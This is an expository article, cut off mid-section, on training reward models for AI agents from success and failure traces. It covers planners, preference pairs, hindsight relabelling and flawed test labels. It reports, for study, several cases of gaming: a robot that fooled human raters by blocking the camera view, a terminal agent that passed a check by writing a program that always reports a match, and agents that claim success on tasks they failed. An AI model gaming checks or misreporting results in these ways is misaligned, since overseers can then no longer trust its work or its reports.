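# Learning reward models from agent success and failure traces

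## Traces, planners and learned rewards

A reward model is a model trained to score behaviour. Developers of AI agents often train reward models on records of past runs. They let an agent attempt many tasks, mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and adjust the reward model until it tends to score the successes higher. On a new task, the agent produces several possible courses of action and follows the one with the highest score.

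Most of these agents run on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. The LLM writes a command, such as a web search or a click, then software executes it and returns the result, which the LLM uses to write the next command. An LLM's output is partly random, so the same agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A reliable way to tell successful attempts from failed ones would raise the success rate without changing the agent.

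### A flight to book

Suppose a user asks an agent for a refundable flight from Boston to Denver on 12 March, for at most $400. The agent searches a booking site and finds two fares, one at $362 and one at $391. It opens the fare rules, which allow a refund only on the $391 fare. It then enters the passenger's name, pays, and tells the user that the flight is booked.

The **trace** of this run is the full record of the task, each action, and each observation (what the site displayed in return). Papers also call it a trajectory, a rollout or a transcript. *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a trace *h* as the agent's actions and observations. It has one more observation than actions because the agent sees the opening page before it acts. The traces of tool-using agents in the test set from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) range from 2 to 64 turns,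 with an average of 10.6.

A **planner** is any procedure that proposes several courses of action and uses a score to choose among them. The candidates may be complete runs the agent has already carried out in a test copy of the booking site, or written plans it has not yet carried out.

The **validity criterion** is the standard that the designers intend a plan or run to meet. For the flight, it might require exactly one reservation, in the right name and on the right date, for at most $400 including all fees, on a fare refundable to the customer's card. The user stated only some of these requirements, but the criterion includes the rest even if no one has written them down.

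An **outcome label** is the recorded verdict of success or failure on a whole trace. It may come from a test program, a person or another model, and its reliability depends heavily on what that judge checked. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, when success depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A program that queries the database therefore gives a better label than one that reads the message. It still misses a non-refundable ticket unless it also checks the fare type.

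Labels can also be too strict. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes an airline-service test in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy booking. The airline's policy forbade changes to that class, so the expected response was a refusal. The model instead upgraded the cabin, which the policy allowed, and then moved the flights, which was scored as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution legitimate but adds that cleverly working around an intended constraint could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. Whether the label was wrong depends on what the airline wanted from its policy, which can't be determined from the label.

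A **reward model** for agents takes a task *x* and a trace *h* and returns a number, *r* = *R*(*x*, *h*), that estimates how well the agent accomplished the task. Some papers call it a verifier or a scorer. Its advantage over a label is that it can score traces nobody has checked.

### What an exact check looks like

Formal planning is a branch of AI in which nobody needs to estimate validity. It describes the world as a set of facts, and each action as a rule with preconditions (facts that must hold before the action) and effects (facts that the action adds or removes). The usual notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A "pay" action for the flight could have the preconditions that the selected fare is refundable and that its price is within the limit, and the effect that the passenger holds a ticket. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025)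 defines a solution as a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one of the goal states.

*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a program that checks such plans and remains a standard tool. The program starts in the initial state, tests whether the first action's preconditions hold, applies the action's effects, and repeats the test for the next action in the new state. A plan is executable if every action passes, and valid if the final state also satisfies the goal. For actions that take time, VAL also tests any condition that must hold throughout.

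Where VAL applies, its verdict can replace a learned score. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM to write plans and took the reward directly from VAL: 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a well-formed plan that stopped short of the goal, −0.1 for a plan that broke a precondition, and 0 for other failures such as bad syntax.

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found bugs that made VAL accept some incorrect plans, and they built a checker with a machine-checked proof of its correctness. Such a proof does not show that the PDDL file describes the world accurately. If the file lists the $362 fare as refundable but the airline does not, even a correct checker will accept a plan that buys the wrong ticket.

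### Why developers learn a score

A booking agent on the open web has no PDDL file to work from. Someone could write one, but Cao and colleagues note that translating ordinary requests into symbols takes expert labour and that a small modelling error can ruin the whole plan. Howey and colleagues conceded that some goals do not fit into any planning language, for instance because they are ambiguous, political or liable to change.

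Without a formal check, the first obstacle is the time and money that grading takes. Anthropic considers expert human graders the gold standard but describes them as slow and expensive. Programmed checks are fast and cheap, but they tend to reject valid solutions that their developers did not foresee. A call to the airline would settle whether a particular fare is refundable, but it is impractical to make eight such calls for each request so that a planner can compare eight candidates.

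Some parts of a criterion also become clear only after an action that the agent cannot undo. The booking site may add a fee at payment, and the customer may learn what "refundable" meant only when cancelling. The airline's rules matter too, and they change. According to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, United announced on 11 November 2026 that it was banning agents from booking for customers, citing security risks and possible conflicts with federal rules. A United booking that was once labelled a success could now breach the airline's terms, even at the same price and with the same refund. A planner needs some estimate of these fees, refund terms and rules before it pays.

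In other cases, people can recognise good behaviour but could not write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and game-playing agents and asked which clip was better. They trained a reward model to predict the answers while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

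### Best-of-N

The simplest planner that uses a score is **best-of-N**, which generates N candidates independently, computes *R*(*x*, *h*) for each, and keeps the one with the highest value. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares reward models this way, with eight runs per task. It also reports pass@N, the share of tasks on which at least one of the N runs succeeds. This is the upper limit for any selection method, since selection can only pick from what the agent has produced.

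Some arithmetic shows how much rides on the score. Suppose that the agent makes a valid booking on 40% of its attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of eight is valid is 1 − 0.6⁸, about 98%. A planner that picked at random among the eight would still succeed only 40% of the time. The quality of the score decides where between these figures the planner ends up, and a score that favours the wrong traces can take it below 40%. (Real attempts are less independent than this. An agent that misreads the fare rules once will probably misread them in most of its eight runs.)

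Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* that best-of-N over whole runs needs N separate environments. An agent that works on a user's own computer has only one, and an agent that completes eight runs on a live booking site buys eight tickets. In such cases the planner has to rehearse in a simulated copy, score written plans before acting, or choose one action at a time, which requires scoring individual steps.

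### Is judging easier than doing?

Best-of-N helps only if judging a run is easier than producing one. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental premise of their method and say that it holds in most agent applications. In their online shopping example, an agent must get several actions right in a row to reach the page for a particular canvas sneaker, but looking at the last page is enough to tell whether it is the right shoe. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) also calls this the working premise of best-of-N.

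The idea that success is easier to recognise than to produce is an assumption, though a reasonable one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces it to computer science and psychology. In computer science, the distinction between P and NP concerns problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find, such as a large sudoku. In psychology, people recognise a name more easily than they recall it. Neither carries over to agents automatically. A reward model makes a statistical estimate from the trace alone, whereas a sudoku checker is exact and has the whole solution. If an agent makes a booking without opening the fare rules, the trace does not contain the fact that determines whether the booking is valid.

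The judge's job is harder than the solver's in one respect. *VerifierBench* (2026) points out that a solver needs only one valid solution, while a verifier must accept every valid solution and reject all others, including those that exploit gaps in its checks.

Measurements on agents give the premise mixed support. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested LLMs that can read screenshots as judges of about 1,300 traces from web and desktop tasks. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, approved 94% of the successful runs but caught only 55% of the failures. At those rates, if one run in three succeeds, about half of the runs it approves are failures. A two-step judging method raised the share of failures caught to 76% but lowered the share of successes approved to 88%.

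*OpenComputer* (2026) compared two kinds of judge with human verdicts on 120 runs in ordinary desktop software. A programmed check agreed with the humans on 113 of them and an LLM judge on 95. Many of the decisive errors were tiny on the screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell that belonged in two adjacent cells. The programmed check could read the application's state directly. Wang and colleagues found that both reward models and LLM judges were much less accurate on long traces.

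Several of these judges were prompted general-purpose LLMs, and a reward model trained on the task may well do better. Developers have to measure how much better for each kind of task.

### From criterion to choice

The designers express what they want as a criterion, traces are labeled against that criterion, a reward model learns to score from the labels, and the planner uses the scores to choose what to do. The criterion, labels, scores and choices can each fail to match what came before.

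The label differs from the criterion when the judge overlooks something. A program that labels flight bookings might check the reservation and the price but not the fare rules, and so record the $362 ticket as a success. People make the same kind of mistake. OpenAI reported that in the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object.

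The reward model adds its own errors to the score because it has to generalise from a limited set of labelled traces. If most of the successful traces ended on a confirmation page, the model may learn to give a high score to any trace that contains one, even if the agent bought the wrong ticket.

The planner then picks the candidate with the highest score, which may be high because the candidate is good or because the reward model overrates it. Searching through more candidates raises the chance that one is badly overrated, and past some point more search can lower the true success rate. This effect is known as over-optimisation.

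## How success and failure traces are collected and paired

A **preference pair** is two traces for the same task, one marked as better than the other. Agents fail in many ways, so developers can pair the same success with many different failures. The failures they choose largely determine which differences the reward model learns to detect.

### Why both traces share a task

If every success in a training set were a simple one-way booking and every failure were a three-city trip, a reward model could order all of the pairs correctly by scoring short requests higher. That would not help a planner, because all of its candidates answer the same request.

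Pairing traces within a task removes this shortcut. To see why, split the score into a part that depends only on the task and a part that also depends on what the agent did: *R*(*x*, *h*) = *a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*, *h*). For a successful trace *h*⁺ and a failed trace *h*⁻ of the same task, the difference in scores is

*R*(*x*, *h*⁺) − *R*(*x*, *h*⁻) = *b*(*x*, *h*⁺) − *b*(*x*, *h*⁻).

When both traces in a pair come from the same task, the task's term *a*(*x*) cancels, so the reward model can rank them correctly only from differences between the traces. The pairs therefore provide no information about *a*(*x*), and a trace that scores 3 on one task isn't necessarily better than a trace that scores 2 on another.

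Both traces in a pair must also be collected under the same circumstances. If the $391 fare sells out between two runs, the second agent may correctly report that no suitable flight exists, and pairing the two traces would then label correct behaviour as worse. In the test set from Wang and colleagues, both traces have the same tools, environment state and user request, and differ only in the agent's behaviour.

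### Sorting repeated runs

The most direct way to get pairs is to have an agent attempt the same task several times, check each result, and pair successes with failures. Three successes and five failures give 15 possible pairs. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this method for LLM outputs in general. Sometimes the runs already exist. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026), a robotics paper, reuses runs from ordinary performance tests, for which developers often record success anyway.

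Only tasks with mixed results yield pairs. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that eight independent runs include at least one success and one failure is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. That is 98% for *p* = 0.4 but only 15% for *p* = 0.02 or *p* = 0.98, so the data come mostly from tasks of medium difficulty. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) made ten trial runs of each task, dropped the tasks on which every run ended the same way, and then collected 50 runs per LLM on each remaining task.

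Sorted runs show the mistakes that the agent really makes, and the difference between success and failure is often easy to detect. Gill and colleagues turned every action and observation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained simple classifiers on about 33 labelled runs of a task and had them predict the outcomes of its other runs. The best classifier for each combination of benchmark and LLM reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.)

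Two natural runs usually differ in many ways. In a booking task, for example, the successful run may also have used a different search phrase and visited fewer pages. The success or failure label doesn't identify which difference mattered, so the reward model needs many pairs to separate that difference from the rest.

Some developers skip pairing and train on single labelled traces. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4 on programming tasks and used each task's tests to label the runs. Holding total data fixed, they found that two successes for every failure generally worked best. For runs by one version of Qwen3-Coder, this mix gave an AUROC of 0.805, against 0.778 with one success for every eight failures. They did not try a higher share of successes because they had too few.

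### Expert runs and human comparisons

A shortage of successes matters less if someone has already solved the tasks. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) paired expert runs with an agent's own failures, a method they call exploration-based trajectory optimisation. They used the pairs to train the agent, with no separate reward model, but a reward model could learn from the same data.

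In one study, researchers first trained Llama 2 7B, a small LLM, to imitate expert runs. The agent then attempted each training task once. If the agent and the expert earned different rewards, the researchers paired their traces; if both completed the task, they discarded both traces. They then trained the agent to make the better trace in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, and had the improved agent repeat the tasks to collect new failures. The average reward rose from 63.1 to 67.4 in WebShop, a simulated online store, and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar variations of the simulated experiments in ScienceWorld.

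Performance improved for two rounds in WebShop and ScienceWorld and for one round in a household simulation, then fell. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, since each round paired new failures with the same expert runs on the same tasks. They also tested a method without expert runs in WebShop, pairing the untrained agent's better runs with its worse ones. Training on these pairs alone lowered the agent's reward from 17.9 to 12.5. Training it first on its own successes raised the reward to 48.4, and adding the pairs raised it further to 51.2.

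A reward model trained on pairs of expert and agent traces might also learn to recognise the expert, because the expert may phrase its reasoning differently or search in a different order. The model might then give low scores to good runs by the agent. Dropping the tasks on which both succeed makes this more likely, because it removes most of the agent's own successes from the data.

People can also rank traces directly. In the 2017 experiments, they chose the better of two short clips of a simulated robot. This method requires no success test, and it can rank two failures when one came closer to the goal. The reward model learns from whatever people can see in the clips, which works well for a backflip. But to compare two flight bookings, a person has to read both traces, including the fare rules. Chen and colleagues designed ARMAP to avoid this work.

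### ARMAP's synthetic pairs

ARMAP produces both halves of a pair automatically, with no expert runs and no human labels. Its pipeline has four steps:

1. An LLM receives a description of what the agent can see at the start, plus a few example tasks, and writes a new task.
2. An LLM agent attempts the task in the environment.
3. The LLM reads the finished trace and rewrites the task to match what the agent actually did. The trace now counts as a success.
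4. The LLM alters some of the actions so that the run no longer meets the rewritten task. The altered run becomes the failing partner.

Chen and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, a freely available LLM, to generate 2,436 pairs for WebShop, 4,064 for ScienceWorld and 37,885 for the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The WebShop pairs took the most text to produce, about 2,700 tokens (words or parts of words) each, because the shop has more elements to deal with.

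Some pairs are much harder for a reward model to tell apart than others. One WebShop task is to buy two 6-watt, 4-ohm speaker units for less than $50. In the successful trace the agent buys a 6-watt model for $28.36, and in the failed trace it buys a similar-looking 20-watt model for $42.66. Both purchases are within the budget, so the reward model has to compare the wattage with the request. A ScienceWorld task is to focus on a jug in the greenhouse and then move it to a box in the kitchen. The failed trace contains the actions "connect painting to kitchen" and "connect agent to bathtub", and the environment rejects the second as invalid, so a reward model can detect the failure without the task description.

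The pipeline labels both traces by how the LLM made them, without running the environment's own success test on either. The first is labeled a success because the LLM wrote the task to fit it, and the second a failure because the LLM was prompted to produce one. An altered trace can therefore be labeled a failure even though it still completes the task. For example, if the LLM swaps the $391 ticket for another refundable one at $395, the booking is still valid.

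### Rewriting the task to fit the run

The third step, hindsight relabelling, is attractive because it turns failures into successes. Ordinary training pipelines for agents discard failed runs, which wastes 60–75% of the data according to *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026). Many of these runs contain good work. In one of Ding's examples, an agent checks seven suppliers and finds one just above the price cap. It fails the task, but its price comparison is complete and correct.

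Ding built a more careful version of this step to train agents rather than reward models. The system drops runs with serious reasoning errors. It then lists what each remaining run achieved, has one LLM write a matching task, and has a second LLM check that the task fits the run. It accepted 2,144 rewritten tasks from 3,000 failed web runs, at a total cost of $2.98.

Some of the rewritten tasks are still wrong. Human annotators rejected 2.9% of a sample of 137 that both LLMs had approved, and 5.9% of a sample of 169 that a single LLM had approved. Without a confidence threshold for acceptance, the rejection rate rose to 15%. ARMAP's pipeline has no second LLM to confirm the fit, so its error rate may well be above 2.9%.

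Even a correct rewrite of the task can distort the data. Suppose that the agent buys the non-refundable $362 ticket. The LLM could rewrite the task as "Book a flight from Boston to Denver on 12 March for at most $400", which the trace does accomplish. But the new task omits the refund condition, which the agent failed to meet. If this happens often, the conditions that the agent tends to miss become rare in the data. A failing trace paired with the new task might break the budget or the date, but it can't serve as an example of breaking the refund condition.

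Ding found that the rewritten tasks covered 14 of 18 task types, compared with 11 for the original successes. Three types, including price-range comparison, appeared only among the rewritten tasks. This adds variety, as Ding notes, but it also means that the rewritten tasks are a different sample from the tasks people set. Relabelling can also change the balance of outcomes. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), it raised the passing share of the data from half to about two-thirds. A reward model trained on those labels one trace at a time might predict success too often.

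The wording of the task can also change. ARMAP's prompt for ScienceWorld instructs the LLM to add detail, and in its example, a task to grow an apple becomes one that also says the job requires growing several plants and cross-pollinating them. Real users seldom include the method in their requests. A reward model trained on these detailed tasks may learn to check a trace against a description of the same trace, which is easier than judging whether it meets a short request.

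*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewrites the instructions for failed robot runs to fit what the robot did, points out that some failures contain only accidental motion and so aren't worth rewriting. The robots learn by comparing several attempts at the same instruction, so when the method writes a new instruction to fit one failed attempt, it scores the whole group against that instruction. If each attempt had its own instruction, the rewards would no longer be comparable.

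### Easy and hard negatives

A **hard negative** is a failed trace that developers have made or chosen to closely resemble a successful one. The speaker pair contains a hard negative, and the jug pair contains an easy one. In the flight example, the successful run books the refundable $391 fare in the right name and for the right date. The table compares three failed runs with it.

| Failed trace | Simplest rule that orders the pair correctly |
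|---|---|
| The agent gets stuck on the search page and never books | Prefer traces that end with a confirmation |
| The agent books the $391 fare for 13 March | Compare the date booked with the date requested |
| The agent books the non-refundable $362 fare for 12 March | Compare the fare rules with the request for a refundable ticket |

The first failure is an easy negative. A reward model can learn no more from pairs like it than the confirmation-page rule, which the $362 booking also satisfies. If the planner's agent nearly always completes a booking, that rule no longer distinguishes between its candidates. The other two failures reach the confirmation page just as the success does, so the reward model can tell them apart from the success only by comparing them with the request.

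The same gap showed up in ARMAP. Chen and colleagues report that their reward model's most common error was overlooking one of several conditions in a task. In one shopping example, it accounted for price and size but missed a requirement about fluoride, which appeared only in the product description. They suggest adding training data with more complex and detailed conditions.

Hard negatives can be mislabeled, because the closer a failed trace comes to success, the more likely it is to have actually succeeded. They can also differ from successes in how they were made. If an LLM edits every failure and none of the successes, a reward model may learn to detect the editing.

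### How Wang and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench

Plan-RewardBench, a test set from Wang and colleagues, shows how much work it takes to control these risks. It contains 1,171 pairs in four groups: planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and handling requests that the available tools can't help with. The set is for testing reward models, but Wang and colleagues also propose using their method to create training data.

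The tasks and their working tools come from an existing collection. Several LLMs attempted each task, with varied prompts and random settings. These natural runs make up 70% of the traces. Another 22% are runs that an LLM edited, and the remaining 8% contain faults inserted by rule. A rule might drop a budget limit, swap one item for a similar one, introduce an arithmetic mistake, or repeat a failed tool call unchanged.

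The edited runs start from traces with high scores. The LLM introduces one fault by changing only the text the agent wrote, leaving the recorded tool calls and results alone. This keeps the two traces very similar but limits the kinds of failure that editing can produce. On the flight task, an edit could make the agent tell the user that a refundable ticket is non-refundable, but it could not make the agent buy the wrong ticket, so such failures have to come from another source. The researchers discard edits that change the user's request or leave telltale differences in format or length.

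A panel of three LLM judges scores every trace from 1 to 5 against written criteria, and the median becomes the trace's score. A trace gets further review if the judges' scores differ by two points or more, if they disagree about a critical fault such as a safety violation, or if candidates tie. The researchers drop cases that remain unclear, then pair a high-scoring trace with a lower-scoring one. Pairs with a one-point gap are classed as hard, and those with a larger gap as easy. Finally, an LLM compares the two traces directly, and the researchers keep the pair only if the LLM also prefers the higher-scoring trace.

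None of the judge models generated traces, which guards against an LLM favouring its own work. But the published list names only two judge models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, for the scoring, the review and the final check. At least two of the three scores therefore presumably came from the same model, and a bias that both models share could go undetected at every stage.

The labels record which trace is better, which is sometimes different from which one succeeded. In one pair, a parent asks whether storms will affect a soccer pickup, but the agent only has tools for finding wallpaper. Both traces wrongly suggest that the agent could look up the weather with other tools. The rejected one also asks which weather website the user prefers, which makes the false impression worse. In another pair, both agents solve an equation correctly, but the rejected one loses a point for adding up 5, 10 and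 15 a second time. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn to prefer efficiency as well as valid results.

Wang and colleagues considered trace length when forming pairs, to keep reward models from identifying the preferred trace by its length. In the hardest planning group, which involves several exchanges with the user, the preferred traces average 6,523 tokens and the rejected ones 6,554. The safety group is an exception, with preferred traces averaging 1,219 tokens and rejected ones 2,233. Refusals are usually shorter than harmful answers, so a reward model that just scores shorter traces higher might do well on those 51 pairs.

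Finally, two people independently chose the better trace in 291 of the pairs, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.86 for safety, 0.81 for unsuitable tools, 0.75 for error recovery and 0.71 for planning. If each annotator picked either side about equally often, *p*ₑ would be 0.5. They would then have agreed on about 93% of the safety pairs and 86% of the planning pairs.

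These figures show that people applying the criteria mostly agree with each other, but not how often they agree with the LLM panel's labels, which is what users of the test set would most want to know. Agreement was lowest in planning, where the preferred trace may be only slightly better than the other.

### How the agent's skill limits the data

Natural runs contain only the behavior of the agent that produced them. If the agent never finds a refundable fare, there is no success to pair with its failures, and if it always opens the fare rules, no trace shows what happens when an agent skips them. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) reports that agents often produce no successes on complex tasks. When there are none, it contrasts the useful steps of a failed run with steps in which the agent repeated itself.

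Ding collected runs from a weak LLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to get a wider range of failures. Later rounds used failures from a newly trained agent, and the share the system could rewrite fell from 71.5% to 66.0% over three rounds. Ding attributes this drop to a more capable agent failing in ways that are harder to rescue.

Gill and colleagues tested whether outcome predictors trained on one agent's runs work on another's. They trained predictors on runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B or GPT-5 mini, and tested each predictor on all three LLMs with new tasks. For each LLM, the predictor trained on its own runs did better than those trained on either of the others alone. For GPT-5 mini, the AUROC was 0.861 with a predictor trained on its own runs, 0.826 with one trained on Qwen's and 0.763 with one trained on DeepSeek's. On LLMs absent from the training data, the average AUROC rose from 0.795 to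 0.835 when the training runs came from two LLMs instead of one. The predictors also received a few labelled runs of each new task. An ordinary reward model does not receive these, so it may carry over less well.

ARMAP's results suggest that the skill of the LLM producing the pairs matters less when the pairs are synthetic. Chen and colleagues trained reward models on pairs from four LLMs of different sizes and used each one to choose among runs by the same 8-billion-parameter agent in ScienceWorld. On familiar kinds of task, the agent scored 35.7 with pairs from the largest LLM (70 billion parameters) and 34.7 with pairs from the smallest (3.8 billion). Rewriting probably accounts for some of this, since it turns whatever a weak agent does into a success. But the agent in this test was fairly weak. A stronger agent would propose plans that the smallest LLM never produced, and the reward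 model would have to score them without having seen anything similar, unless its developers also collected pairs from that agent's proposals.

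## What a success label does and does not certify

An outcome label can be wrong under the validity criterion in two ways. A **false positive** is an invalid run labelled a success, such as a booking on the non-refundable $362 fare. A **false negative** is a valid run labelled a failure. Even a correct label leaves out most of what happened during the run, including its cost and side effects.

### Where labels come from

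| Source | What it examines | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | What the agent's code does on chosen inputs | They miss faults on other inputs, or demand details that the task never stated |
| Final state of the environment | Records or files after the run | The checker confirms the requested change but overlooks others |
| People | The parts of the trace they read | They are slow, and they disagree about long traces |
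| Model judge | The text of the trace | Confident wording can sway it, and its verdict can vary |
| The agent's own report | Nothing beyond the agent's claim | Agents often report success on tasks they failed |

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared people and LLMs as judges of long runs. Two human annotators agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake (a kappa of 0.77). Among the LLM judges on software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of the runs it called faulty were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the faulty runs. The choice of judge can therefore make a whole set of labels too strict or too lenient.

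### How hidden tests label a patch

Coding agents get many of their labels from tests. A typical task comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and consists of a bug report (an "issue") and the code as it stood before the fix. The agent writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. It never sees the tests that decide its label, which fall into two groups:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the original code and must pass after the patch. They check that the bug is gone.
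- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass on the original code and must still pass. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

A coding agent's patch counts as a success only if it passes every test. Before adding a task to a training set, developers usually check that the original programmer's fix passes the tests and that the unpatched code fails them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that this check shows only that a pass is possible. The tests may still reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones.

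In tasks from pandas, a Python library for data tables, tests failed a correct patch and passed a faulty one. One task was to add a warning when users pass JSON text directly to a function, but the issue did not give the wording. The hidden test required the original programmer's exact sentence, so a correct patch with a differently worded warning failed. On another task, a patch passed every test even though it ignored one of the function's options.

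### The SWE-Gym audit

Zhang and colleagues measured how common these errors are in SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 such tasks for training coding agents. Removing duplicates and unusable tasks left 2,265 to audit.

Two LLMs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, looked for false negatives by comparing every check in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue. If either LLM suspected that a check could reject a correct patch, each wrote a "witness", a patch that followed the issue but differed from the programmer's fix in the suspect detail. A task counted as flawed only if a witness failed the tests and the LLM that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. For 374 tasks, mostly ones where the LLMs disagreed or were unsure, each LLM reviewed the other's witness and the two debated. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

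Of the 2,001 tasks whose checks the LLMs judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that failed a correct fix. In about half of these tasks, the tests checked for behaviour not requested in the issue. In others, they required an unstated interface, an exact string or an arbitrary design choice.

The errors were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. The researchers had Qwen3.5-9B, a small LLM, attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a test that failed correct fixes, a flaw the researchers could not remedy by clarifying the issue. The same was true of 20% of the tasks it solved only some of the time.

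The LLM's results support the audit where clarifying the issue helped. On 154 tasks with a clarified issue, the LLM succeeded in 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average, while its results stayed the same on 92 tasks that were not edited. On one task, it went from no successes to seven after the researchers added a sentence stating the error message that the test expected.

Running the tests shows that they depend on the suspect detail, but an LLM still decided whether each witness was reasonable. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspect checks without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed that 33 demanded something that neither the issue nor the code settled, so the 55% figure may be somewhat high. The problem also occurs outside SWE-Gym. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test set that people had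 already screened, found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks reject correct solutions.

To measure false positives, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches that passed the tests on audited tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if both LLMs judged it wrong and a script showed that it changed behaviour that the programmer's fix left unchanged. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong and another 37.3% were undetermined. The rule can't detect an incomplete fix that leaves existing behaviour intact, so the true share is probably higher. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of several benchmarks, looked for incomplete fixes by removing one piece of the reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, the cut-down patch still got full marks.

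### What the audit did for training

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. They used the test results directly as the reward, without a reward model. Each training set had 512 tasks. The original and audited sets were matched in difficulty, while the set without never-solved tasks was easier. The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved, averaged over three training runs.

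| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the LLM before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on audited tasks beat training on the original ones by 2.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. The results of individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged across both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. The two sets also differ in which tasks they contain, so better labels may not explain the whole gain.

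Dropping tasks that the LLM never solved is a common shortcut. It removes many bad labels but didn't help much here, because the training method compares eight attempts at the same task and the LLM learns only when their rewards differ. Flawed tasks that the LLM never solved made up 11.1% of all groups of eight attempts but only 0.9% of the groups it learned from. Flawed tasks that it sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups it learned from, and the shortcut keeps these tasks.

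In one group for the pandas warning, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that reproduced the original sentence earned the reward, and four others failed only because of their wording. Preference pairs have the same weakness because they also come only from tasks with mixed results. A reward model trained on pairs from this group would learn to score the original sentence higher than other wordings.

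The extra tests in the last row caught about a quarter of the false positives, but benchmark results did not detectably change. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so they can't show whether the agent wrote fewer wrong patches. *Auditing Reward Hackability* cites a preregistered experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points.

### Defective tasks for terminal agents

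Artificially generated tasks may have worse labels. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined TMax, a pool of about 14,400 tasks for agents that work by typing commands. GPT-5.4 read each task's instructions, checker and setup files, without running them, and found defects in more than 60% of the tasks. The most common defect, found in 40.4% of tasks, was a checker so weak that an agent could pass without solving the task. In two other pools, 89.9% and 96.7% of tasks had defects.

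In one task, the agent had to write a replacement for a program that compares software version numbers. The supplied program was broken and reported a match for every input the agent tried. The agent noticed this, wrote a replacement that always reports a match, and passed. In another task, an agent had to configure a web server to listen at 127.0.0.1:8080. It did so but failed because the checker searched for a line containing only the port number.

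These verdicts come from an LLM, GPT-5.4. Yao and colleagues had a second LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, judge 120 of the tasks independently. It agreed with 94 of GPT-5.4's 105 "defective" verdicts but only 6 of its 15 "clean" verdicts, so the share of sound tasks may be even lower than reported.

An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on 3,500 filtered tasks averaged 19.4 on four benchmarks, compared with 17.7 for one trained on 3,500 random tasks. Label quality may account for only part of the difference, because the filter also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 could not solve in two attempts, and the better agent's training included a penalty for repeating commands.

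### When the agent reports its own success

The easiest label to obtain is the agent's own report of whether it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim to have completed tasks that they failed. Its main data were 9,876 runs by eight families of LLM on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test. A program compared each run's final state with the expected one and marked 1,730 runs as failures.

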